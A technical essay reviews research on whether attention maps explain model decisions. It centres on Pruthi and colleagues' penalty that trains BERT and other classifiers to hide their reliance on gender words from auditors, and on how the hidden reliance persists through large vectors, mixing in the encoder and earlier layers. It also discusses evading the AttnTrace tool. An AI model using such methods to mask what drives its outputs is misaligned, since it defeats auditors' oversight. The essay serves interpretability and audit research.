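On the occupation task, the mean version of the penalty reduced BERT's attention mass on gender indicators from 13.9% to 0.01% without changing its accuracy of 97.2%. The embedding classifier kept the most attention on these words, but its 1.3% is still only a fifth of what they would get if every word had the same weight, so an attention map would barely highlight "Ms."

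The admissions task gave a more mixed result. Pruthi and colleagues report that the penalty again lowered the attention mass while the classifiers kept their original performance. BERT did keep its performance. Its accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.7% with the penalty, compared with 74.7% after ordinary training and 68.2% without rank and percentile. But the BiLSTM classifier's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.2% at $\lambda = 1$. A BiLSTM classifier that never saw the rank or percentile reached 74.7%, so the manipulated one may well have stopped using them.

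On the sentiment task, the method failed for the two smaller classifiers. The embedding classifier's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.9% at $\lambda = 0.1$, where the review still had an attention mass of 36.4%. At $\lambda = 1$ its accuracy fell to 48.4%, no better than guessing. The BiLSTM classifier dropped from 76.9% to about 61% at either setting, still better than guessing. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90% while its largest attention mass on the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%. The researchers suspected that the smaller classifiers had too few parameters to stay accurate with a low attention mass on the review.

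They also applied the penalty to networks that produce an output sequence, where attention weights indicate which input word a network uses for each output word. Three of these tasks were artificial (copying a sequence of symbols, reversing it and swapping neighbouring pairs), and the impermissible token was always the input symbol that determines the next output. With $\lambda = 1$, its attention mass fell from at least 94% to at most 0.03%. Accuracy was 99.8% for reversing and swapping, and 92.9% for copying. The penalty reduced performance more clearly in translation from English to German. As the attention mass on the matching English words fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. A network without attention scored 14.9.

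### Inferring reliance from accuracy

Pruthi and colleagues infer that the manipulated classifiers rely on gender words because these classifiers are more accurate than ones trained without the words. The inference is very convincing for gender identification, where the manipulated classifiers were right at least 99.2% of the time and the best classifier without pronouns reached 72.8%. The pronouns define the labels, so it is hard to see what else could explain the 26-point gap. The researchers also tested reliance on pronouns more directly in this task by setting the remaining weights on them to zero after training.

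For occupation, the gaps are only 2 to 3 points. BERT misclassified about 252 of the 5,037 test biographies when the gender words were anonymised, and about 141 when the words were present and the mean version of the penalty was used. The argument depends on this difference of 111 biographies, or 2.2 points. It is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test biographies, since its standard error is about 0.4 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent.

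Instead of relying on "she", the manipulated classifiers could have used proxies that carried no penalty, such as "husband" or first names. Habacker and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that names like "Mark" were never on the list of impermissible tokens. But the classifiers trained on anonymised texts could use the same proxies, and they still scored 2 to 3 points lower. Proxies therefore probably don't explain this gap, though they may account for some of the gender information that the manipulated classifiers use.

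The impermissible tokens don't include first names, so the penalty could move attention from "he" to "Mark". An auditor who saw this in the attention map could still suspect that the classifier uses gender. A developer who wanted to fool the auditor could add first names to the impermissible tokens.

The penalty may also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the hidden words. In the admissions task, BERT's accuracy rose by up to 2 points when the researchers added the penalty. Penalizing attention to useful words is unlikely to improve accuracy, so the rise is presumably variation between training runs. A single comparison of two occupation classifiers could be off by a similar amount. The pattern is more credible because it appears in all three designs and at both settings of $\lambda$.

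The rule for choosing checkpoints could have admitted a model that had almost entirely stopped using gender words, because the rule's 2% tolerance is nearly as wide as the accuracy gap between classifiers with and without those words. For BERT, it allows accuracies as low as about 95.2%, and the classifier without gender words reached 95.0%. The argument that the models still used gender words therefore has to rest on the chosen checkpoints' test accuracies, which were between 97.1% and 97.4% for BERT, well above the minimum.

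A swap test on the manipulated classifiers would have tested their reliance on gender words more directly, but the researchers report none for the occupation task. Such a test might also have found more reliance than the gap of 2 to 3 points suggests. The anonymised classifiers were trained without gender words, so the gap measures only the accuracy that other words could not replace. A manipulated classifier might use "she" in many biographies where an anonymised classifier would have reached the same label from the person's specialty, and changing the pronoun could alter those predictions too.

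### The replication

Pruthi and colleagues presented their results at a computational linguistics conference in July 2020, and the replication by Habacker and colleagues followed in May 2021. Habacker and colleagues reran the original code and also rewrote the BERT classifier with a different software library. They trained every classifier five times from different random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results. Pruthi and colleagues do not say whether their classification figures are averages. Habacker and colleagues left out the admissions task because its letters are private, and they also left out the human study.

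Habacker and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the original results for every model and every available dataset. For occupation, the penalty again lowered the attention mass to a small fraction of its ordinary value, and accuracy hardly changed. The next table compares the gaps used to infer reliance on gender words. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points, and the ranges cover both values of $\lambda$ and, for BERT, both versions of the penalty.

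| Occupation classifier | Gap in the original | Anonymised, replication | With penalty, replication | Gap in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.4 | 93.4 | 96.1–96.3 | 2.7–2.9 |
| BiLSTM | 3.1–3.4 | 93.6 | 96.5–96.6 | 2.9–3.0 |
| BERT, original code | 2.1–2.4 | 95.8 | 97.1–97.3 | 1.3–1.5 |
| BERT, rewritten | – | 95.2 | 96.8–97.1 | 1.6–1.9 |

The gaps for the two smaller classifiers largely persisted in the replication. BERT's gap shrank, mainly because BERT did better without gender words than in the original experiment. With the original code, the remaining gap is between 65 and 76 test biographies. This is smaller than the 2% tolerance, so on these figures the rule could admit a BERT checkpoint that doesn't use gender words at all. The averages still differ in the same direction in both versions of BERT. Standard deviations would show how reliable these averages are,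 but the replication reports them only for the sentiment and sequence tasks.

Other figures differed more from the original results. Without pronouns, BERT identified gender correctly in 82.3% of the Wikipedia biographies, up from 72.8%, which still leaves a gap of more than 17 points. On the occupation task, the largest attention mass in any head of the ordinary BERT classifier was 65.5% instead of 99.7%. The BiLSTM classifier at $\lambda = 0.1$ kept 3.7% of its attention on gender indicators, compared with 0.08% before. Habacker and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention mass may depend more on chance during training. If so, two honest developers who train the same network on the same data could get quite different attention maps.

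In the replication, Habacker and colleagues also tested whether the smaller classifiers failed on sentiment because they had too few parameters. They enlarged the word vectors from 128 numbers to 256 and then 512, which evidently didn't help. At $\lambda = 1$, the embedding classifier reached 51.8%, 51.0% and 51.8% at the three sizes, and the BiLSTM classifier reached 64.9%, 62.1% and 57.3%.

They propose instead that the task gives a classifier no other useful words to rely on, because every word of the review is impermissible and the Wikipedia sentence is useless. This cannot be the whole explanation, since BERT kept its accuracy under the same conditions when they ran the original code. The accuracy of their rewritten BERT did fall at $\lambda = 1$, from about 91% to 85.4% with the mean version and 86.0% with the maximum version. They think slightly different training settings probably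 caused the difference but did not confirm it.

On the sequence tasks, the replication reached 99.9% for copying at $\lambda = 1$, compared with an average of 92.9% in the original. The five original runs had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so one or two bad runs probably lowered that average. In translation at $\lambda = 0.1$, the attention mass fell only to 16.8%, compared with 7.0% in the original.

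### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these training experiments on a newer language model. The original results give some reason to expect the penalty to work on one, because BERT, the largest of the three networks, was the only one that kept its accuracy on all four tasks. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and the experiments cover only classifiers and small sequence networks.

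The nearest test on a newer model involves an attacker who can change only the input, not the model. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a tool that uses attention weights to find the passage in a long input that led a language model to a particular output. Its evaluation includes an attacker who adds text to a malicious passage and optimises that text to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give the answer the attacker wants while assigning little attention to the passage. The attacker had trouble getting the attention low enough to escape the tool, even though the defender made this easier by checking only one layer. A developer who trains with the attention penalty can change every parameter of the model, so the attacker's difficulty is weak evidence about what a developer could do.

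A search for unusually large attention weights in the last layer would probably not flag the gender indicators in the manipulated BERT classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues, where these words had an attention mass of 0.01% or less on the occupation task. Some tool builders still assume that large attention weights reveal a biased model. *AtPatch* (2026) describes a debugging tool for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, and starts from the hypothesis that a biased model may attend excessively to protected attributes. Its evidence includes an image classifier with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The trigger had an average attention weight of 0.71 over 100 successfully attacked images, but nothing indicates that anyone had trained this classifier to keep that weight low.

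## How a model can use a word it gives almost no attention

The attention penalty acts only on the weights at the step that feeds the prediction. A gender word can still affect the outcome if its vector is very large or if other words' vectors contain information about it. In BERT, the CLS token could also pick up gender information in one of the eleven layers the penalty does not cover. In their two smaller classifiers, Pruthi and colleagues found evidence of large vectors and of information in neighbouring words. The explanation for BERT is an inference from the network's design.

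### A small weight on a large vector

In the embedding classifier, each word contributes its attention weight times its pull, $\alpha_j (w \cdot h_j)$, and the penalty applies only to the weight. If training lowers the weight on "she" and raises the word's pull by the same factor, the contribution stays the same. The table shows this for the text "She practices medicine", with invented numbers and $b = 0$. A positive sum again means "physician".

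| Word | Score before | Weight | Pull | Contribution | Score after | Weight | Pull | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1 | 0.576 | 3.15 | 1.815 | −4 | 0.009 | 200 | 1.815 |
| practices | 0 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.000 |
| medicine | 0 | 0.212 | 1 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | 2.027 | | 1.000 | | 2.310 |

In the second attention map, "practices" and "medicine" are equally dark, and "She" is almost white but supplies 79% of the sum. If "he" has the same score and a pull of −200, replacing "She" with "he" changes the sum to −1.320, and the classifier predicts "surgeon".

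A word's vector can have a low score and a very large pull because the classifier computes the two with different trained vectors, the query $q$ for the score and $w$ for the pull. In the simplest case, each word vector has two numbers, $q$ is $(1, 0)$, and $w$ is $(0, 1)$. The score then depends only on a word's first number and the pull only on its second. The vector of "she" goes from $(1, 3.15)$ to $(-4, 200)$, which lowers its score and raises its pull.

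With 128 numbers there is far more room. For almost any $q$ and $w$, one can construct a direction that affects the pull and has no effect on the score:

$$u = w - \frac{q \cdot w}{q \cdot q}\, q$$

$q \cdot u$ is zero, while $w \cdot u$ is positive unless $q$ and $w$ lie along the same line. Adding a positive multiple of $u$ to the vector of "she" therefore raises the word's pull without changing any attention weight in any text.

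Training can find this solution without any help from the developer. The slopes of the decision $s$ and of the penalty $R$ for the vector of an impermissible token are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j} = \alpha_j \big[\, w + (w \cdot h_j - w \cdot c)\, q \,\big], \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial h_j} = \lambda\, \alpha_j\, q$$

The classification loss moves the vector along both $q$ and $w$, but the penalty moves it only along $q$ and so does not oppose its growth along $w$. The vector can probably keep growing even after its attention weight has become small. The slopes of the loss and the penalty both shrink with the weight, but Habacker and colleagues trained these classifiers with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes.

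Pruthi and colleagues tracked the lengths of the pronouns' vectors while training manipulated models on gender identification, the task in which pronouns define the labels. The lengths increased considerably in the embedding classifier but not in the BiLSTM classifier.

The attention masses may explain why the two classifiers differ. In the embedding classifier, the mass on pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, so their pull has to grow about 124-fold to keep their contribution constant, or somewhat less if a smaller contribution still produces the right label. In the BiLSTM classifier, the mass fell from 96.8% to less than 0.000001%, so the vectors would have to grow by a factor of nearly 100 million to compensate.

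### Gender in the neighbouring words' vectors

A BiLSTM can do without large vectors because its encoder mixes the words before the attention step. Write $x_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th word before the encoder, and $f_j$ and $g_j$ for the running summaries in the two directions:

$$f_j = F(f_{j-1}, x_j), \qquad g_j = G(g_{j+1}, x_j), \qquad h_j = [\,f_j,\; g_j\,]$$

At "practices", $h_j$ can therefore differ according to the pronoun before it. If someone changes the pronoun and the attention weights stay the same, the decision changes by

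$$\Delta s = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(w \cdot \Delta h_j)$$

Only one term in this sum contains the pronoun's own weight. Suppose that weight is zero and the other two words have weights of 0.5 each. If the pull at "practices" is 2 after "She" and −2 after "He", and the pull at the third word stays the same, changing "He" to "She" raises $s$ by 2. This can happen with ordinary vectors, and the attention map would still be blank at the pronoun.

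Pruthi and colleagues tested for this by setting the attention weights on the pronouns to zero after training. This removes what the pronouns contribute through their own vectors but keeps what the encoder has already copied into other vectors. The test texts are 1,127 biographies, half of them labelled female, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Manipulated model, gender identification | Accuracy before zeroing | Accuracy with pronoun weights at zero | Ordinary training on anonymised texts |
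|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 99.2–99.4% | about 50% | 66.8% |
| BiLSTM | 100% | over 99% | 63.3% |

The BiLSTM classifier made at most 11 mistakes, even with no direct contribution from the pronouns. It could not have done this from names and other hints alone, since a BiLSTM trained on anonymised texts reached only 63.3% accuracy. The classifier's encoder must have copied information about gender from the pronouns into the vectors of other words.

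The embedding classifier cannot pass information between words before the attention step, and its accuracy fell to chance when the last few per cent of attention disappeared. Nearly all of its accuracy had therefore depended on those tiny weights. This is stronger evidence for the effect of large vectors than the growth in their lengths. The classifier also did worse than the one trained on anonymised texts, so it had apparently learned little from names.

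In gender identification, the only task for which Pruthi and colleagues report the zeroing test, nothing except the pronouns could have produced high accuracy. High accuracy after zeroing therefore shows that information about gender travelled through other words. In the occupation task, a classifier might keep its predictions because "she" influenced the neighbouring vectors or because it used the person's specialty, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

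How much mixing occurs in BERT is known from Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, who studied the network as its developers released it. They asked how strongly the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$ responds to a small change in each input word $x_i$, and expressed the answers as shares:

$$c_{i,j}^{\,l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

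They computed these shares for 408 short texts containing 21,723 tokens. The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions, and nearby tokens generally contributed more than distant ones.

Even so, a trained linear transformation, followed by a search for the most similar word vector in the text, recovered the right token for 93% of the last-layer vectors. A vector can therefore be identifiable as "practices" and also contain information about the word before it. The shares measure sensitivity to small changes, so they do not measure how much of the mixed-in information concerns gender.

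### Earlier layers of BERT

In the manipulated BERT classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues, CLS could have collected information from gender words before the last layer, the only layer that the penalty covered. Mixing between words cannot explain how these classifiers used gender words, because those words could pass information only to CLS.

Write $c^{(l)}$ for the CLS vector after layer $l$. Leaving out some details, a BERT layer computes

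$$c^{(l)} = G_l\Big( c^{(l-1)} + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}^{(l)}\, f_h^{(l)}\big(x_j^{(l-1)}\big) \Big)$$

Here $x_j^{(l-1)}$ is the vector of token $j$ after the previous layer, $f_h^{(l)}$ is the transformation that head $h$ applies to it, and $G_l$ stands for a rescaling step and a small network. The penalty lowers $\alpha^{(12)}$ on gender words but not $\alpha^{(1)}$ to $\alpha^{(11)}$. Each layer also adds in the previous CLS vector without an attention weight. If gender information enters the CLS vector in layer 5, for example, it can reach layer 12 without any attention to "she" there.

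Neither Pruthi and colleagues nor Habacker and colleagues report the CLS weights in the earlier layers, so this explanation is an inference from the architecture. Alternatively, the last layer could make up for its small weights with very large vectors. On the occupation task, the mean version of the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ reduced the attention mass from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, a factor of more than 13,900.

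Vector lengths in BERT normally vary much less than that. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the transformed vectors $f(x)$ in the released network. In the head where their lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of about 13. Training with a penalty could widen this range, but a further thousandfold increase seems unlikely in a network that rescales its vectors in every layer. The model more probably uses the word through its earlier layers.

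Setting BERT's last-layer attention weights from CLS to the gender words to zero would help show when information about gender reaches CLS. If the predictions hardly change, that information must have reached CLS before the last layer.

A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor would have no reason to cut any connections. In an unmodified BERT, "practices" can pick up gender information from "Ms." in the first layer, and CLS can get it from "practices" in a later layer. Extending the penalty to the CLS weights in all twelve layers would leave this path open, because the penalty would not apply to the weights from "practices" to "Ms.".

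### Different runs, different workarounds

The solution a network finds also depends on its random seed. Pruthi and colleagues compared manipulated models that differed only in their seed, on tasks that involved copying, reversing or swapping symbols. Some networks put their attention one or two positions away from the input symbol they needed, where the encoder had presumably stored a copy of it. Others put all their attention on the first vector, which can hold a summary of the whole input because the encoder for these tasks reads the sequence in both directions.

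A network that always uses the first vector resembles one with no attention mechanism, but it performed better. In preliminary experiments, the researchers switched off attention in such networks, and a few still outperformed the network built without it. The researchers suggest that attention can help during training even when the finished network does not use it.

Results varied widely between runs at the weaker penalty setting. On the swapping task with $\lambda = 0.1$, the attention mass on the relevant symbol averaged 24.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. Habacker and colleagues obtained a mean of 15.2% and a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Nobody has published the same comparison for the occupation classifiers. If they vary as much, an auditor who has worked out how one manipulated model hides a word cannot expect the next one to hide it the same way.

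Networks can also learn very different attention weights without interference. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next closing bracket in sequences where "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. Most of the trained networks did not focus their attention on the last unmatched open bracket, which is where a person would look, although all of them were right at least 97% of the time.

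The researchers trained networks from 40 random initialisations and compared their attention weights on a sequence of 16 brackets. For each pair of networks, they added up the squared differences between the weights. The average total was 2.20 for networks with information about word position and 2.27 for networks without it, compared with 2.85 for weights drawn at random. It fell to 0.24 only when they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth.

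Wen and colleagues also proved a result about what this task requires. A pair of brackets that has already closed has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions should cancel. With $e$ for the score from the current position and $v$ for the transformed vector after subtracting its mean, the condition is

$$\exp(e_{\text{open}})\, v_{\text{open}} + \exp(e_{\text{close}})\, v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

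Under mild assumptions, a two-layer network of this kind must satisfy the condition if it predicts optimally for sequences of every length. The condition constrains products of weights and vectors but leaves the weights themselves largely free. It even allows a network to weight every earlier bracket equally, which would make its attention map a uniform grey. Networks that the researchers restricted in this way still reached more than 99%.

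Bracket sequences are very different from biographies, and these networks had only one attention head per layer. But the experiment shows that an attention map can fail to show which input matters even when nobody has tried to hide it.

### How far the output determines the weights

Brunner and colleagues approached the same question from the other end. They asked whether one could work out a head's attention weights from its output, given the vectors it combines. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $a$ be the row of $n$ weights from one token, and let $T$ be a table with one transformed vector per row. The output is $aT$. Another row of weights $a + \tilde{a}$ gives exactly the same output if

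$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde{a}_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

Every head in BERT compresses each vector to 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of $T$ can be independent. In a longer text of $n$ tokens, some rows are combinations of others, and weight can shift between them without changing the head's output. The weights must also add up to 1, which leaves at least $n - 65$ independent ways to change them. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so small enough changes keep them positive. The median biography in the occupation data has 72 tokens, so its weights can change in at least seven independent ways.

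The result of Brunner and colleagues helps a developer hide a word only when other vectors can stand in for it, for example because the encoder has mixed them. In the first half of the "She practices medicine" example, the developer can keep the sum at 2.027 while lowering the weight on "She" from 0.576 to 0.478, setting the weight on "practices" to zero and giving "medicine" 0.522. The weight on "She" cannot fall any further because "practices" has no weight left to remove. If only one word's vector contains the gender, the amount of gender in the output determines that word's weight.

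*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out a gap in the proof. A head cannot produce arbitrary weights, because it computes its scores from query and key vectors that also have only 64 numbers each. The table of scores between all pairs of tokens therefore has at most 64 independent rows. The researchers took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each that were valid by the earlier criteria. The head could not have produced any of these sets, because each required a table of scores with more than 64 independent rows.

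Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are unique more often than Brunner and colleagues had implied, but not always. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose their alternative weights at random, and a deliberate search might find alternatives that a head can produce. The correction also matters less for a BERT classifier, where the prediction uses only the weights from CLS in the last layer. Those weights form a single row, which can never exceed the limit of 64.

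### Measures that could reveal the word

Kobayashi and colleagues propose shading each word by the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_j$. In the example with two-number vectors, "She" scores 1.815 after the manipulation and "medicine" scores 0.495, so "She" is the darkest word again.

In ordinary BERT, this measure differs from attention weights mostly for special tokens and punctuation. The separator token SEP, which marks the end of a passage, often has a very large attention weight. But its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds little to the output. Across the vocabulary, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. Pronouns are among the most common words in English, so unusually long vectors for "he"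 and "she" might make an auditor suspicious.

A vector's length is only a proxy for its effect. The classifier's last layer depends on the vector's component along particular directions, so a developer could enlarge $w$ in the direction of gender while keeping the word vectors short. In a one-layer classifier, the contribution $\alpha_j (w \cdot h_j)$ is a better measure, and it also shows which class the word makes more likely.

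Brunner and colleagues suggest a different correction, which they call effective attention. It subtracts the part of the weights that $T$ cancels out, leaving the part that affects the output. In middle layers, this removed the peak at SEP. Texts of fewer than 64 tokens normally have nothing to subtract, so "She" would keep its weight of 0.009 in the example.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer to change the network so that only one set of attention weights can produce a given output. They either use fewer numbers in each key vector, or use more numbers (512) in each vector that a head combines and add up the heads' outputs. Neither change reduced accuracy on ten classification datasets. With key vectors of 64 numbers, the second design classified 87.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the usual design. Unique weights can still be misleading, since a weight of 0.009 on a vector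 of magnitude 200 may be the only one that fits the output.

Other methods ignore the attention weights and measure how the prediction responds to each input word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for two of these methods, applied to a classifier with a single attention layer. The first method uses the gradient, the slope of the decision with respect to a word's vector. For one head and no extra transformations, the paper's gradient formula reduces to the expression for $\partial s / \partial h_j$ given above. In the manipulated example, the gradient's length is 1.79 for "She", 1.25 for "practices" and 0.82 for "medicine", so the pronoun again ranks first.

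A common way to find out which class a word supports is to multiply the gradient by the word's vector. For "She", this correctly shows that the word is important but gets the direction wrong. The result is −5.36, which would mean that the pronoun counts against "physician". It is negative because lengthening the vector slightly would lower the word's attention score, and its attention weight would shrink faster than its pull toward "physician" would grow.

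The other method is LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records the predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. For long texts, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME value in a one-head classifier is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\big( \alpha_j\, (w \cdot v_j) - \alpha_j^{*}\, (w \cdot v_j^{*}) \big)$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that the head combines for word $j$, and the starred terms belong to the placeholder that LIME substitutes for that word. The value is proportional to the word's contribution minus the placeholder's. The formula closely matched LIME's output on a 99-word review. The proof assumes that scores and vectors stay within fixed bounds as texts get longer. This assumption suits ordinary classifiers better than one with a greatly enlarged vector for "she".

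The next table compares these measures across the three routes. In the last row, the entries for mixing and for earlier layers follow from how the methods work, not from the theorems of Lopardo and colleagues, which cover only one layer.

| Measure | Large vector | Gender in neighbours' vectors | Earlier layers of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, each head of the last layer | missed | missed | missed |
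| Attention weights from CLS, every layer | missed | missed | revealed |
| Weight times vector length | usually revealed | missed | revealed if applied to every layer |
| Effective attention | missed | missed | revealed if applied to every layer |
| Network with unique weights | missed | missed | missed |
| Setting the weights on gender words to zero | revealed | missed | revealed if applied to every layer |
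| Gradient or deletion of input words | revealed | revealed | revealed |

Measures limited to the attention step cannot detect mixing, because the vector labeled "practices" does contribute to the prediction but also carries information from other words. Detecting mixing requires tracing the influence back through the encoder to the original words, as the gradient does, or changing the words and rerunning the whole classifier.

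## Tests of attention as an explanation in models nobody manipulated

Even when an auditor knows that a classifier was trained in the ordinary way, it is unclear whether its attention map shows which words the classifier relied on. Jain and Wallace opened the dispute over this in 2019, some months before Pruthi and colleagues published their deceptive training method. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. In classifiers with a BiLSTM encoder, they found that neither held consistently.

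### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven two-class tasks, including film reviews, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge summaries, and also trained models for question answering and sentence comparison. They ranked the words in each test text by attention weight. They also ranked them by the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed, and by leave-one-out, which meant deleting each word in turn, rerunning the classifier and recording how much the output changed.

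They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average values for four tasks, with ranges where the two predicted classes differ. The classifier in the last column processes each word separately before the attention step.

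| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, words kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

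A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the attention weights and the gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. When the model processes each word separately, the figure for film reviews is about 83%. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the difference, because each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text.

They acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise that lowers $\tau$. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average about 0.2 to 0.25 higher than attention's agreement with either. They could not rule out that attention ranks the few most important words correctly and only the rest badly. This matters a great deal for an attention map, because readers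 mostly look at the darkest words.

### Different weights, same prediction

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained classifier and its word vectors but replaced the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and took the median change in the output. One negative film review had its largest weight on "waste". The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling changed this by a median of only 0.006.

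They then searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction almost the same. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac12 \sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j \alpha'_j \ln\frac{\alpha'_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \tfrac12(\alpha_j + \alpha'_j)$$

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no word has weight in both sets. In the invented text "Ms. practices medicine", the words had weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and exchanging those of "Ms." and "practices" gives a divergence of 0.25. The search allowed the predicted probabilities in the two-class tasks to change by at most 0.01. For many texts, it found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, the alternative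 weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction was still 0.01.

The invented example shows why the encoder matters. When the words keep separate vectors, swapping those two weights lowers the sum $s$ from 1.575 to 0.425 and the probability of "physician" from 0.83 to 0.60, far more than the search would allow. But if an encoder has mixed the words so thoroughly that the vector at every position has a pull of 1.575, any weights give the same sum, because the weights always add up to 1.

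The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the summary state the diagnosis almost directly. Gender indicators could have a similar effect in a biography, so an occupation classifier trained without manipulation might behave more like the diabetes classifier than the film review classifier. Jain and Wallace did not test such a task.

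They concede that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention mechanism itself. They also consider that a text may contain several sufficient reasons for one prediction, so an attention map could show only one of them. They think this would be acceptable in some uses and a problem in others.

### How many weights to remove before the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention step, rather than the original words, by importance. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the last layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

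Serrano and Smith first tested only the largest sentence weight, in hierarchical networks that weight the words within each sentence and then the sentences. Removing this weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith point out that a text can contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the right class.

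Next they removed attention weights, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, few removals should be enough. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. This comparison largely avoids the problem of repetitive texts, because repetition makes the decision harder to change under any ranking.

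Changing a network's decision usually took fewer removals with the attention ranking than with the random ranking, but often more than with the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for most texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks that weight single words after a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until very many of the weights had been removed, even in texts with hundreds of words.

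The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed much sooner in networks whose encoder mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in networks without an encoder, where attention ranked the vectors about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and fails as a ranking in the settings they examined. They tested only the final attention layer and no network with several heads, so the results do not directly cover BERT.

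### Uniform weights and different seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results of Jain and Wallace but objected to their alternative attention weights. Training adjusts the attention mechanism together with the other layers, but Jain and Wallace's search detached the weights from those layers by choosing them separately for each text. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, whose contributions add up to one number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result. No single trained model had produced the alternative weights, so nobody had shown that a model could use them consistently.

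They proposed four tests. The first checks whether a task needs attention at all, by training the same BiLSTM classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the classifier finds.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
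| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention improved the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that such tasks are a poor test of attention as an explanation. They dropped the two news tasks but kept the short reviews as a borderline case. The hockey and baseball posts had by far the weakest correlations of the seven classification tasks in Jain and Wallace's experiments. This supports the objection, but the diabetes and anemia tasks benefit from attention and still had correlations of only about 0.4.

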